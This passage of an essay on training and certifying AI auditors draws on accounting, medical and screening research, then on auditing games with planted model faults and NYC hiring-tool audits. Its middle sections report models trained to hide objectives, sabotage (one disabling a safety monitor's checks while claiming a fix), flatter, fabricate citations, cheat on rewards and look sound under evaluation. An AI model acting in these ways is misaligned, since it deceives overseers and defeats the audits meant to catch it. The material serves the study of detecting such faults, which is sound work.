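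AI courses could create the same mismatch. A lead-auditor course teaches ISO/IEC 42001 requirement by requirement, but a hospital that complains about missed tumours in children won't mention a requirement. A student might know the rules on impact assessments well and still not think of them when reading the complaint. As a simple exercise, students could sort the same twenty faults twice, first by the requirement each one breaks and then by the people it could harm.

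### Explanations work better than marks

Bonner and Walker (1994), in *The Effects of Instruction and Experience on the Acquisition of Auditing Knowledge*, compared several ways of teaching ratio analysis, which auditors use to spot signs that accounts might be wrong, such as a jump in profit as a share of sales with no obvious cause. The experiment combined two kinds of instruction with different kinds of practice. "How-to rules" give the steps, and "understanding rules" give the reasoning behind them. After practice, some participants received only the right answer (outcome feedback), and others received an explanation.

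| Instruction | Practice and feedback | Did participants gain knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | No practice | No |
| Either kind | Practice without feedback | No |
| How-to rules | Practice with outcome feedback | No |
| Understanding rules | Practice with outcome feedback | Yes |
| Either kind | Practice with explanatory feedback | Yes |

An invented AI example suggests why the reasoning behind a rule matters. A student learns the rule "report any gap in accuracy between hospitals of more than five percentage points". In the practice case the gap is three points, so the student clears the software, and the tutor says only that this was wrong. A student who knows only the rule may decide that the limit should have been two points. A student who understands that an average can hide poor results for a small group might work out the real problem, which is that the software fails on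 children at both hospitals. An explanation from the tutor would have helped either student.

Explanations take more time and more experienced staff than outcome feedback, and under time pressure they may be wrong or not given at all. Bonner and Walker therefore see teaching understanding rules and then giving outcome feedback as a substitute that needs less of both. When they wrote, firms and universities mostly taught how-to rules for ratio analysis, which would have left juniors with how-to rules and outcome feedback, the combination that failed.

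Later experiments support the value of explanation. Stuart found that accounting students who received training and practice with explanatory feedback made more accurate judgements than students who practised without feedback or students who had neither training nor practice. In *Knowledge Acquisition in Auditing* (2001), novice auditors learned to assess property valuations. Explanatory feedback helped them, and so did explaining to themselves why a valuation was or wasn't reasonable. The two together helped more than either alone, and self-explanation costs a course provider almost nothing.

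By this standard, someone who works through PECB's Company A case at home is practising without feedback, because the case has no printed answers. An online exam result is hardly better, since candidates can't tell from a total score which finding they misjudged or why. Having a tutor discuss students' written nonconformities one by one is much closer to the methods that worked.

The order of teaching matters too. Bonner and colleagues recruited 29 accounting undergraduates and 36 MBA students. In a first session of about half an hour, each student learned to classify nine accounting errors, either by part of the business or by type of mistake. One or two days later, the students watched a series of 49 errors, each shown for ten seconds. Some categories appeared 7 times, others 14 or 28. The students then estimated how common each category had been and divided 100 hours of audit work among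 the categories.

The students' estimates and plans matched the true frequencies more closely for the classification they had learned beforehand. Learning the other classification after watching the errors did not close the gap. This is a good argument for putting the course before the first real audit, because people seem to remember experience better when they already have categories for it. However, AI auditing has no agreed list of failure types to teach, and a poor list might lead trainees to misclassify their first experiences.

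All these experiments tested participants on narrow tasks soon after the lesson. The results support particular ways of teaching, but none of the experiments measured what participants later found in real audits.

### Courses that teach suspicion

Carpenter, Durtschi and Gaynor (2011), in *The Incremental Benefits of a Forensic Accounting Course on Skepticism*, looked for lasting effects of a course on investigating fraud. They tested students on the first and last days of the course and again seven months later, and compared them with students who had taken two ordinary audit courses and with a panel of fraud experts.

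The test case contained an unusually small bad debt expense, the cost a company records for customers who won't pay. Understating this expense inflates profit. After the course, students rated the risk of fraud higher than they had before, and higher than students who hadn't taken the course did. Once they had also seen a list of possible warning signs, their ratings did not differ significantly from the experts'. The improvement was still there after seven months, an unusually long follow-up for research on auditor training.

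Carpenter and colleagues treat higher risk ratings as a sign of greater scepticism, which is reasonable for a suspicious account. But a student who had become suspicious of everything would also have given this account a high rating. The results contain a hint of this, because trained students generally considered the warning signs more relevant than the experts did, while students without the course considered them less relevant. The course may have made students more concerned than the experts, and only a case with an innocent explanation could show whether they now raised more false alarms.

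Some techniques help only experienced people. In an experiment that the University of Illinois described in 2017, a prompt to look for deception improved experienced auditors' ability to detect fraud, but audit students given the same prompt did no better than chance. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, thinks that bright newcomers tend to see fraud where there is none and learn over the years not to raise false alarms. Training may therefore need to encourage very experienced auditors to voice their suspicions and give beginners practice in dropping unfounded ones.

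A simulation can measure both tendencies if it includes the right material. *Does Fraud Training Help Auditors Identify Fraud Risk Factors?* (2012) tested 369 experienced auditors on a complex simulated audit containing 15 planted warning signs, so elaborate cases are feasible on a large scale. An auditor who notices 9 of the 15 signs has a detection rate of 60 per cent. The simulation must also include oddities with good explanations, because otherwise an auditor who reported every item would get full marks. These oddities make it possible to measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that an auditor wrongly reports as faulty.

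### What medicine shows about transfer

Medicine has much better evidence on whether simulation carries over to practice, because researchers can observe trainees with patients and record what happens to the patients. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook et al., 2011) combined the results of 609 studies covering more than 35,000 trainees. The simulations included mannequins, models of body parts and virtual-reality equipment. Most of the studies compared simulation with no training.

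Cook and colleagues expressed the benefits in standard deviations, which measure how much people's results normally vary. Simulation improved knowledge by about 1.2 standard deviations, behaviour with real patients by about 0.8, and patients' results by 0.5, less than half the gain in knowledge. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 1.2 puts the average trained person ahead of about 88 per cent of untrained people, while a gain of 0.5 puts them ahead of about 69 per cent.

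*Patient Outcomes in Simulation-Based Medical Education* (Zendejas et al., 2013) reviewed 50 studies that measured effects on patients. It found that simulation had a benefit of 0.47 over no training, close to the earlier estimate. The benefit over other kinds of teaching, such as lectures or supervised practice, was 0.36, with enough uncertainty that the true figure could be zero.

Skills learned in simulation will probably transfer less well in AI auditing than in medicine. Many medical simulations teach a procedure, such as guiding a tube into a vein, and a good model arm lets trainees practise much of what their hands must do. A simulated audit has to reproduce a search through an unfamiliar organisation when nobody has told the auditor what is wrong. The medical results support simulation for the more procedural parts of an audit, such as drawing a sample or recalculating the selection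 rates of a hiring tool.

### Rare faults

Serious failures may also be too rare for trainees to learn from in the field. Nobody knows how many AI audits involve one. Suppose, for illustration, that the prevalence, the share of audited items that contain the fault, is 2 per cent. The chance of meeting at least one in *n* audits is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

A trainee who takes part in three audits, enough to meet the experience rule in ISO/IEC 42006, has about a 6 per cent chance of encountering at least one serious failure. Over thirty audits the chance is about 45 per cent. An auditor would need 35 audits for a better than even chance, and 114 for a 90 per cent chance. These figures include failures the auditor encounters but doesn't notice. If a beginner detects half the serious failures they encounter, the chance of finding at least one in thirty audits is 26 per cent. Financial auditors have the same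 difficulty with fraud.

People also seem to search less well when what they are looking for is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, similar to X-rays of suitcases. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything gave up sooner.

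Fleck and Mitroff (2007) challenged this explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They let people correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Some volunteers had apparently seen the target just after pressing "no" out of habit. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in more complicated pictures, even when they could correct themselves.

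The effect also appears among professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 breast X-rays to radiologists' normal workload over several months. Half of the added X-rays showed cancer, but there were so many routine images that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 images as a separate set, so that half the cases were positive, they missed 12 per cent.

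Audits are slower than any of these tasks. An auditor has days to go back to a document, and a colleague reviews the file, so the percentages don't apply to audits. But auditors might share the habit of stopping early. An auditor who has opened forty release records and found them all sound has some reason to skim the next one, and having a fixed time to finish the audit is another.

A possible remedy comes from airport security, where a short burst of frequent threats with feedback seemed to keep screeners alert for a while afterwards. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli, Rubinstein and Horowitz (2013) tested 125 new screeners on simulated bags. In the first three rounds, at most 5 per cent of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained one, and the screeners learned at once whether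 they were right. Threats were rare again in the fifth round, but the screeners detected more of them than in the first three. The study doesn't establish how long this improvement lasts.

Many airports also add false threats to real work. Software places the image of a weapon in the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Similarly, a certification body's supervisor could, with the client's agreement, put an invented release record with no impact assessment into the folder a trainee is about to check, and tell the trainee that evening. AI developers can also build models with hidden faults for auditors to find. The planted faults have to look like real ones, or auditors will learn to recognize planted faults rather than real ones.

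### How far to trust an alarm

Prevalence also changes what an auditor's suspicion is worth. Take an auditor with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, both invented for the example. The chance that an alarm is right is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the prevalence. The table applies this to 1,000 audits.

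| Audits with a serious fault | Correct alarms | False alarms | Faults missed | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 50 | 100 | 89% |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 90 | 20 | 47% |
| 20 (2%) | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |

The auditor is equally skilled in every row. When half the cases in a course contain a serious fault, a student's suspicions will nearly always be right. But about six in seven of the same student's suspicions will be wrong in the field if serious faults are as rare there as in the bottom row.

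An alarm that is right 14 per cent of the time is still useful, because it picks out companies seven times as likely as average to have a serious fault, and an auditor can follow it up before telling the client. The danger is that people may overreact to the false alarms. Suppose the auditor becomes more cautious, so that the false alarm rate falls to 1 per cent and the detection rate to 50 per cent. In 1,000 audits with 20 serious faults, false alarms drop from 98 to about 10, and half of all alarms are now right. The auditor looks more reliable to colleagues and clients, but misses 10 serious faults instead of 4.

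Whether that is a good trade depends on how long false alarms take to investigate and how serious the missed faults are. If each false alarm takes two days, the cautious auditor saves about 176 days but misses six more faults, which is roughly 29 days saved per missed fault. That might be sensible for software that sorts office supplies, but 29 days seems a short time to spend finding a serious fault in software that looks for tumours.

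Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing best practices*, which draws on 40 studies of fraud, recommends that managers give positive feedback for appropriate scepticism even when it doesn't uncover a misstatement. Otherwise, a junior auditor who spends a day on an inconsistency and finds an innocent explanation may learn to ignore the next one. Tutors can do the same when they mark simulated cases, by giving credit for a well-chosen follow-up question even if the answer is reassuring.

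### Skills that invented cases can build or distort

No published study appears to have followed AI auditors from a course into real audits and measured what they found. Evidence about their training therefore has to come from accounting, medicine and airport security, each of which differs from AI auditing in important ways.

Evidence from other fields is most encouraging for skills with a clear right answer. Simulated cases can probably teach people to classify faults, recalculate results, compare a plan with the records of what happened, and connect a finding to a requirement. A tutor can explain a mistake within the hour, and students can try a new case the same day. In a week, a student could see more cases with a missing impact assessment than in several years of real audits.

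Judging how serious a fault is, or whether a company's tests were good enough, is harder to teach with simulated cases. The answer given as correct is the case author's opinion, and if that opinion is wrong, a confident explanation of it will make students' judgment worse. The neonatal programme drew on the knowledge of nurses who had learned from their patients' outcomes whether they were right. Few people in AI auditing have had their judgments tested in this way, so a case author who interviews experienced auditors may collect habits that nobody has checked.

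Cases can also give students false expectations about where evidence comes from. The case folder usually contains everything needed to solve the case, whereas at a real company the revealing test report may be held by a team the auditor hasn't thought to interview, or may not exist. Students working from a folder also never have to question an irritated client. In the experiment that IFAC described, young auditors were much less willing to ask for more evidence in person than by email, and someone who has only requested documents from a tutor hasn't practiced overcoming that reluctance. Role play with an actor who stalls, changes the subject and offers the wrong file would prepare students for some of this.

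The most likely distortion is that students come to expect a serious fault in every case. Company A's flaws were in the text for the candidate to grade, and even when a case hides its flaw, students learn to keep looking until they find one. That persistence is useful in an exercise but prepares them poorly to decide that an audit has been thorough enough and the company is sound.

A course could start with many faulty cases, since they give more practice per hour, and then make faults rarer. For a final exercise, students might review 40 short files, two with a serious fault and ten with something odd but harmless. The tutor would report both the faults each student missed and the sound files they wrongly failed. Two faults are too few to measure one student's detection rate, because a student who finds 80 per cent of such faults on average still has a 36 per cent chance of missing at least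 one of the two. But a class of 30 would have 60 chances to find a fault, enough to give the provider a rough idea of whether its course works.

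## Practice on AI models with planted faults

In an auditing game, researchers train an AI model to have a particular flaw, then ask auditors to investigate the model without telling them what the flaw is. PECB's Company A case states its flaws in the text, but here the auditors have to find the flaw themselves in a working AI system. Afterwards, the researchers compare the auditors' conclusions with the flaw they planted. This is seldom possible after a real audit, because usually no one knows what there was to find.

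### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game for their 2025 paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their planted fault involved reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. Reward models sometimes give high scores to unhelpful answers, so a language model can pick up unhelpful habits.

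Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a copy of the model using the same three stages of training. In the first stage, they trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or give numbers with needless decimal places. In the second, they rewarded answers that exploited these biases, except for five. In the third, they trained the model not to reveal its objective when asked.

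The five omitted biases served as a check, and the copy exploited them too. This suggests that training had produced a general tendency to write whatever a reward model would supposedly score highly. An auditor who reported only that the model kept recommending films would have missed the cause of that behavior.

Four teams looked for the cause in the original model, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can label. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the cause.

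The difference in access is the obvious explanation, though the one unsuccessful team may also have been weaker or unlucky. The successful teams had an advantage that real auditors may lack, because the training data included documents about the biases the model exploited. A developer whose model picked up a fault by accident would have no such documents.

The replication also shows that the same planted fault can be much harder to find in another model. When Marks and colleagues had the original model write the user's next message, it revealed something about its biases in 1.2 per cent of samples. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant", it did so in 11.4 per cent. Both methods almost always failed on the copy, which used a different base model and somewhat different training. Two candidates examined on different versions would therefore not face equally difficult tests.

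### AuditBench

Players can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and testing on one model can't show which methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models by planting each of 14 flaws in four ways. One flaw makes the model invent citations about AI safety. Another makes it give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treat everyone else normally.

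An AI agent audited the models. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses about the flaw, and another AI model checked whether any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion (the model continues a raw text), with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
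| Summaries of earlier tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which changes the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest | 22.3% |

Two of these tools made the agent worse at auditing. Honesty steering often led models to report faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent did less questioning of its own.

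The agent also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One model's flaw was that it grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described exactly that, but the agent mistook it for flattery. A human trainee could easily make the same mistake, so a tutor marking such an exercise should look at the evidence the student collected as well as the final answer.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaws. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 flaws. The easiest models had learned the flaw from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and then received a stronger form of training against admitting it.

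The scoring was generous, giving full marks to an agent with one right guess and nine wrong ones. A human auditor who reported nine false findings would soon lose the client. Every model also had a planted flaw, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed, so the results are more useful for comparing tools than for judging what AI auditors can do now.

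### People and AI agents together

The auditing game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included three models trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two benign ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, for example, one saboteur switched off the monitor's checks and reported that it had fixed the problem. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to escape detection.

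Petri first produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's pre-release audits of new models, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs, and he classified all of them correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert looking for faults that nobody had tried to hide.

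Petri's summaries and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. The test conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but the averages hid it. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 conversations, if 10 score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.04. The benign models also misbehaved more than the ones Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs' scores stand out less. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Students could practise this with a folder of real test conversations and an automated summary that leaves out the important ones.

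AI models sometimes find more planted faults than people do. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people carried out 104 audits of research records and fully identified 17 per cent of the planted faults, while three of the best AI models identified 26 to 32 per cent.

AI auditors also raise false alarms, and changing their instructions can greatly change how many. In one experiment in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor reviewing scientific programs flagged 87.7 per cent of the faulty ones and 68.7 per cent of the correct ones. When the researchers asked it to judge a single step instead of the whole problem, those figures fell to 72.8 and 36.0 per cent. The auditor then missed more faulty programs, but its alarms were stronger evidence of a fault, because it was twice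 as likely to flag a faulty program as a correct one, up from 1.3 times.

### Planted faults and natural ones

If planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, or just different, a good score in a game may be a poor predictor of performance in a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem with AuditBench. Training a model to have one narrow flaw changes a small part of it that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. They responded by planting each flaw in several ways and training the models to conceal it, but they don't know which version is closest to a natural fault.

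Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models from an earlier collection. The quality of the models' ordinary conversation had fallen to about 86 per cent of the original model's level, and they scored only 47 per cent on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. An auditor might notice the strange writing and never look for the fault, or might learn less from a model that has stopped explaining its answers.

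Wang and colleagues then built medical models, each with one of three planted biases: favouring rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent audited 163 of these models. It was best at recovering the race bias and worst at recovering the age bias. It also did better when the bias appeared more often in a model's written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

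Faults were sometimes easier and sometimes harder to find in more damaged models. One of the researchers' tools, which reads words from a model's internal activity, revealed more about the gender bias in models that had lost more of their conversational ability, but less about the race bias in models that had lost more of their medical accuracy. To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend blending the trained model with the original. In one model with the age bias, a blend with 80 per cent of the added training showed the bias about as often as the unblended model and behaved more normally in other ways.

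Sometimes the planted fault barely appears. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench, and only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. A candidate who examined one of the other six and reported no fault might deserve credit.

Kane and colleagues also tested whether a method that works on planted faults also works on faults that nobody planted. The method trains a suspect model on blatant examples of a behaviour, but allows only a small share of the model's adjustable numbers to change. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour more easily than one that doesn't. The method separated five small models with planted faults from five sound ones, after ten other ways of bringing out the faults had failed.

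They then tried the method on two public models with faults that nobody had planted. A Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. With 5 per cent of the numbers free to change, the model reached 64 per cent of the score it got from unrestricted training on that behaviour. It reached 0 per cent for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model. In the other model, Google's Gemma, the method picked out a tendency to write as if in distress after several exchanges.

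This is the best evidence so far that success on planted faults can carry over to natural ones. But other researchers had already discovered both natural faults, so Kane and colleagues knew which examples to use. They haven't established how often the method misses a fault or raises a false alarm. Also, the experiment tested a tool, and a person's skill may not carry over in the same way.

AI agents have found natural faults without such a hint. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also brought out some unplanned behaviour in Claude 4, including what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. Nobody can calculate the agent's detection rate for Claude 4, because nobody knows how many faults it missed.

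Researchers can also create the conditions for a fault and let it develop. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model trained on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, and in simulated tests it also attacked computer systems without permission. It appeared sound in tests with no obvious grader and no reward for bad behaviour. One of the researchers writes that ordinary behavioural evaluations hardly reveal the problem. Such a model would make a more realistic exam for auditors than one that has learned a list of odd habits, but the examiners would first have to work out everything wrong with it.

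Participants in a game also know that somebody has probably planted something, so they will keep looking longer than an auditor who expects a routine audit. Organisers can partly correct for this by including models with no planted faults and not revealing how many there are, but participants will still know that they are in a game.

### The parts of an audit that a model leaves out

A model is only part of what an auditor examines. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) treat model tests as one kind of evidence, alongside logs, documentation and development records. The auditor has to judge whether the combined evidence is enough to support a claim. They also note that failures can come from interactions between a system's parts. For example, the X-ray company's model could be sound, but a hospital's computers might shrink the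 images before the model receives them. An auditor who has only the model would not discover this problem.

A game also has no client, so trainees get no more practice at questioning reluctant people than they would from a case folder. Nobody disputes their findings or uses the renewal of a contract to put pressure on them.

A course could give students a model with a planted weakness on children's X-rays, a folder of impact assessments that discuss only adults, and an hour with an actor playing the head of testing, who insists that the software has passed every check. The tutor could mark separately whether the student found the weakness, noticed the gap in the assessments, and connected the two. This would cost much more than a multiple-choice exam, and someone would have to check that the weakness was as hard to find as the tutor intended.

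### Scoring a person

An exam with planted faults could measure a candidate's detection rate directly, but it would need many faults. If a candidate finds a share *d* of *n* independent faults, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*) / *n*).

A candidate who finds 16 of 20 faults has a *d* of 0.8, with a margin of about 18 percentage points either way, so their true rate could plausibly be anything from 62 to 98 per cent. A method better suited to small samples gives a range of 58 to 92 per cent, which is hardly more precise. The table assumes that each model has one fault and takes two hours, as much time as Bowman had for all five.

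| Planted faults | Margin around a measured rate of 80% | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 points | 20 |
| 20 | ±18 points | 40 |
| 50 | ±11 points | 100 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 200 |
| 250 | ±5 points | 500 |

The exam would also need sound models to measure false alarms. Even a candidate who cleared all 20 sound models could still wrongly flag up to about 14 per cent of sound models in the long run. Testing a candidate on 20 faulty and 20 sound models would take 80 hours, or two working weeks.

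Twenty faults are still enough to tell a weak candidate from a strong one. If the pass mark is 16, a candidate who finds 60 per cent of such faults in the long run has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance rises to 63 per cent for someone who finds 80 per cent of them, and to 96 per cent for someone who finds 90 per cent. The exam could therefore keep out people who miss many faults, but it couldn't fairly rank those who pass.

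Putting several faults in each model would save time, but an auditor who understands how one fault works may find the others easily. An examiner therefore learns less from four faults in one model than from four in separate models. Repeated attempts don't make up for having few different faults. AuditBench's agent made 896 attempts with each set of tools, but these covered only 14 different faults, and a fifteenth could have been much harder.

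Medical laboratories take repeated proficiency tests, in which an outside organisation sends several laboratories samples whose contents it knows and compares their results with the right answers. Under US federal rules for clinical laboratories, known as CLIA, a laboratory typically receives five samples three times a year for each regulated test and must usually get at least four of the five right. Staff must handle the samples in the same way as patients' samples and may not discuss the results with other laboratories before the deadline. Otherwise, the score would reflect special care or another laboratory's help.

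An AI auditor who received five models three times a year would examine 60 in four years. If all 60 contained a fault, the margin of error around a detection rate of 80 per cent would shrink to about 10 points. At two hours per model, the work would take 30 hours a year. PECB already requires its Lead Auditors to spend that much time on professional development, at 90 hours over three years.

Proficiency testing assesses a whole laboratory, including its equipment and procedures, and the same approach would suit audit firms. A certification body could have its usual team examine the models with its usual software. Accreditation bodies could then compare firms' scores, and a firm could use its score as evidence that its way of evaluating auditors works.

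Exam faults planted in models would be harder to keep secret than the contents of a laboratory's test samples. A blood sample runs out, but anyone with a copy of a model can keep it, and a candidate can describe the fault to a friend in one sentence. AuditBench's models are public, which makes them good for practice but unsuitable for an exam. Examiners would need new models for every round and would have to check that each round was about as hard as the last.

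No credential for AI auditors appears to use a scored test on models with planted faults yet. PECB, ISACA, BSI and BABL AI use exams, workplace feedback and final projects, and an employer can't learn from these what share of known faults an applicant would find.

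## AI audits compared with failures that others found

Nobody plants faults for a real audit, but an outsider sometimes finds a fault afterwards. A regulator may investigate the audited company, or researchers may test its software. If the audit report is public, anyone can then check whether the auditor recorded the same fault.

### What a fair comparison needs

An auditor's finding can be compared with an outsider's only if both judged the same obligation over the same period. A platform can follow a rule during a 2024 audit and break it in 2025. The outsider may also be wrong, or may read the law more strictly than the auditor had reason to.

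Few cases meet these conditions, and they form a biased sample because successful audits usually leave no public trace. Suppose a group of companies has 20 serious faults, and their auditors find 16. The companies quietly fix 14 of those, which leaves four faults that the auditors missed and two that they reported but the companies ignored. If outsiders later uncover half of each kind, the public hears about three faults, only one of which the auditors had reported. The auditors' detection rate appears to be 33 per cent when it is 80 per cent. Faults that nobody uncovers have the opposite effect, making the rate look too high because they never count as misses.

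An auditor can miss a fault for four reasons. The auditor may lack the skill to recognise it, or the audit's scope may exclude it. The client may refuse access to the necessary data or staff. Or the auditor may avoid a subject or tone down the result because they depend on the client for future work. Poor training is to blame only if a better-trained auditor with the same instructions, access and client would have found the fault.

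### What a New York bias audit calculates

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. As a result, outsiders can read an unusual number of real audit results.

For tools that select applicants, the auditor compares selection rates, as in the earlier example of the retailer. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

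Other tools give each applicant a score. For these, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median of all applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women scored above the median, a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 18 of them are men, 2 per cent of women and 18 per cent of men get an interview. The required calculation doesn't measure this ratio, which is 0.11.

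Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that the law's measure can underestimate bias, using theoretical examples and real recruitment data. They worked at Holistic AI, which produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues later collected. At least some auditors therefore knew about the problem, and the main cause of such a miss is the law's narrow scope. A conscientious auditor could add a calculation at the employer's real cut-off, if the employer reveals it.

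The city's rules also leave much to the auditor's judgement, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The rules specify the ratios, but not how the auditor should get access to the tool, what further evidence to collect, or whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

### Which audits the public sees

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for jobs. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to its tool. Of the 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said it didn't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing report or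 notice breaks the law.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but some auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

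Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits from 44 reports, up to November 2024. In 53 per cent of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result. Wright and colleagues had 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each. If nine in 386 ratios are low and the low ones are scattered at random, a report with 30 ratios has about a 51 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − (377/386)³⁰).

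Some unfavourable numbers therefore reach the public. When an employer withholds an audit because the ratios are poor, the auditor has succeeded in finding the problem, but the employer has not disclosed it. Training auditors better would not add these audits to the public record.

### Missing and invented data

In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. They calculated how much this could matter. If the tool selected *s* of *n* women, and *x* further applicants are of unknown sex, the women's true selection rate could be anywhere between

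*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose 20 applicants of unknown sex are added to the example in which the tool selected 40 of 100 women. If all 20 were women, the women's rate would be 33 per cent (40/120) if the tool rejected them all and 50 per cent (60/120) if it selected them all. With the men's rate still at 50 per cent, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1. Under these extreme assumptions, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8, compared with 28 per cent if the unknown applicants have the same make-up as the rest.

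Poor access to data is the main cause here, because an auditor can't make applicants state their race. But a skilled auditor could report the range of possible values beside the ratio, so that readers would know how little the ratio proves.

Some auditors did much worse. The law allows them to use test data when an employer has too little real data, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on test data. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Random scores treat every group alike except by chance, so the results can't show whether the tool is biased. In other audits, the selection rates didn't match the numbers of applicants in the same table. A lack of skill could plausibly explain both problems, since an auditor who understands the ratio should object to random scores and should catch the wrong rates by checking the division.

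Auditors' accounts show how the other causes hinder audits. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). The law places its duties on employers, but the vendors of the tools often hold the data, and auditors said they had to press vendors for it. Non-disclosure agreements sometimes blocked access. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population has one.

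One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Interviewees cited backgrounds as different as social statistics, software engineering and occupational psychology as the basis for their competence. They disagreed about whether an auditor may advise the client. Another department of the employer's own organisation carried out some early audits.

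Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. Its clients may have withheld any failed audits, or the auditor may be lenient with the clients who pay it.

### Two reviews of the same 32 audits

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's AI hiring law, reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one breach. The New York State Comptroller then reviewed the same set and identified at least 17 potential breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17 were real, the city's reviewers found at most about 6 per cent of the breaches.

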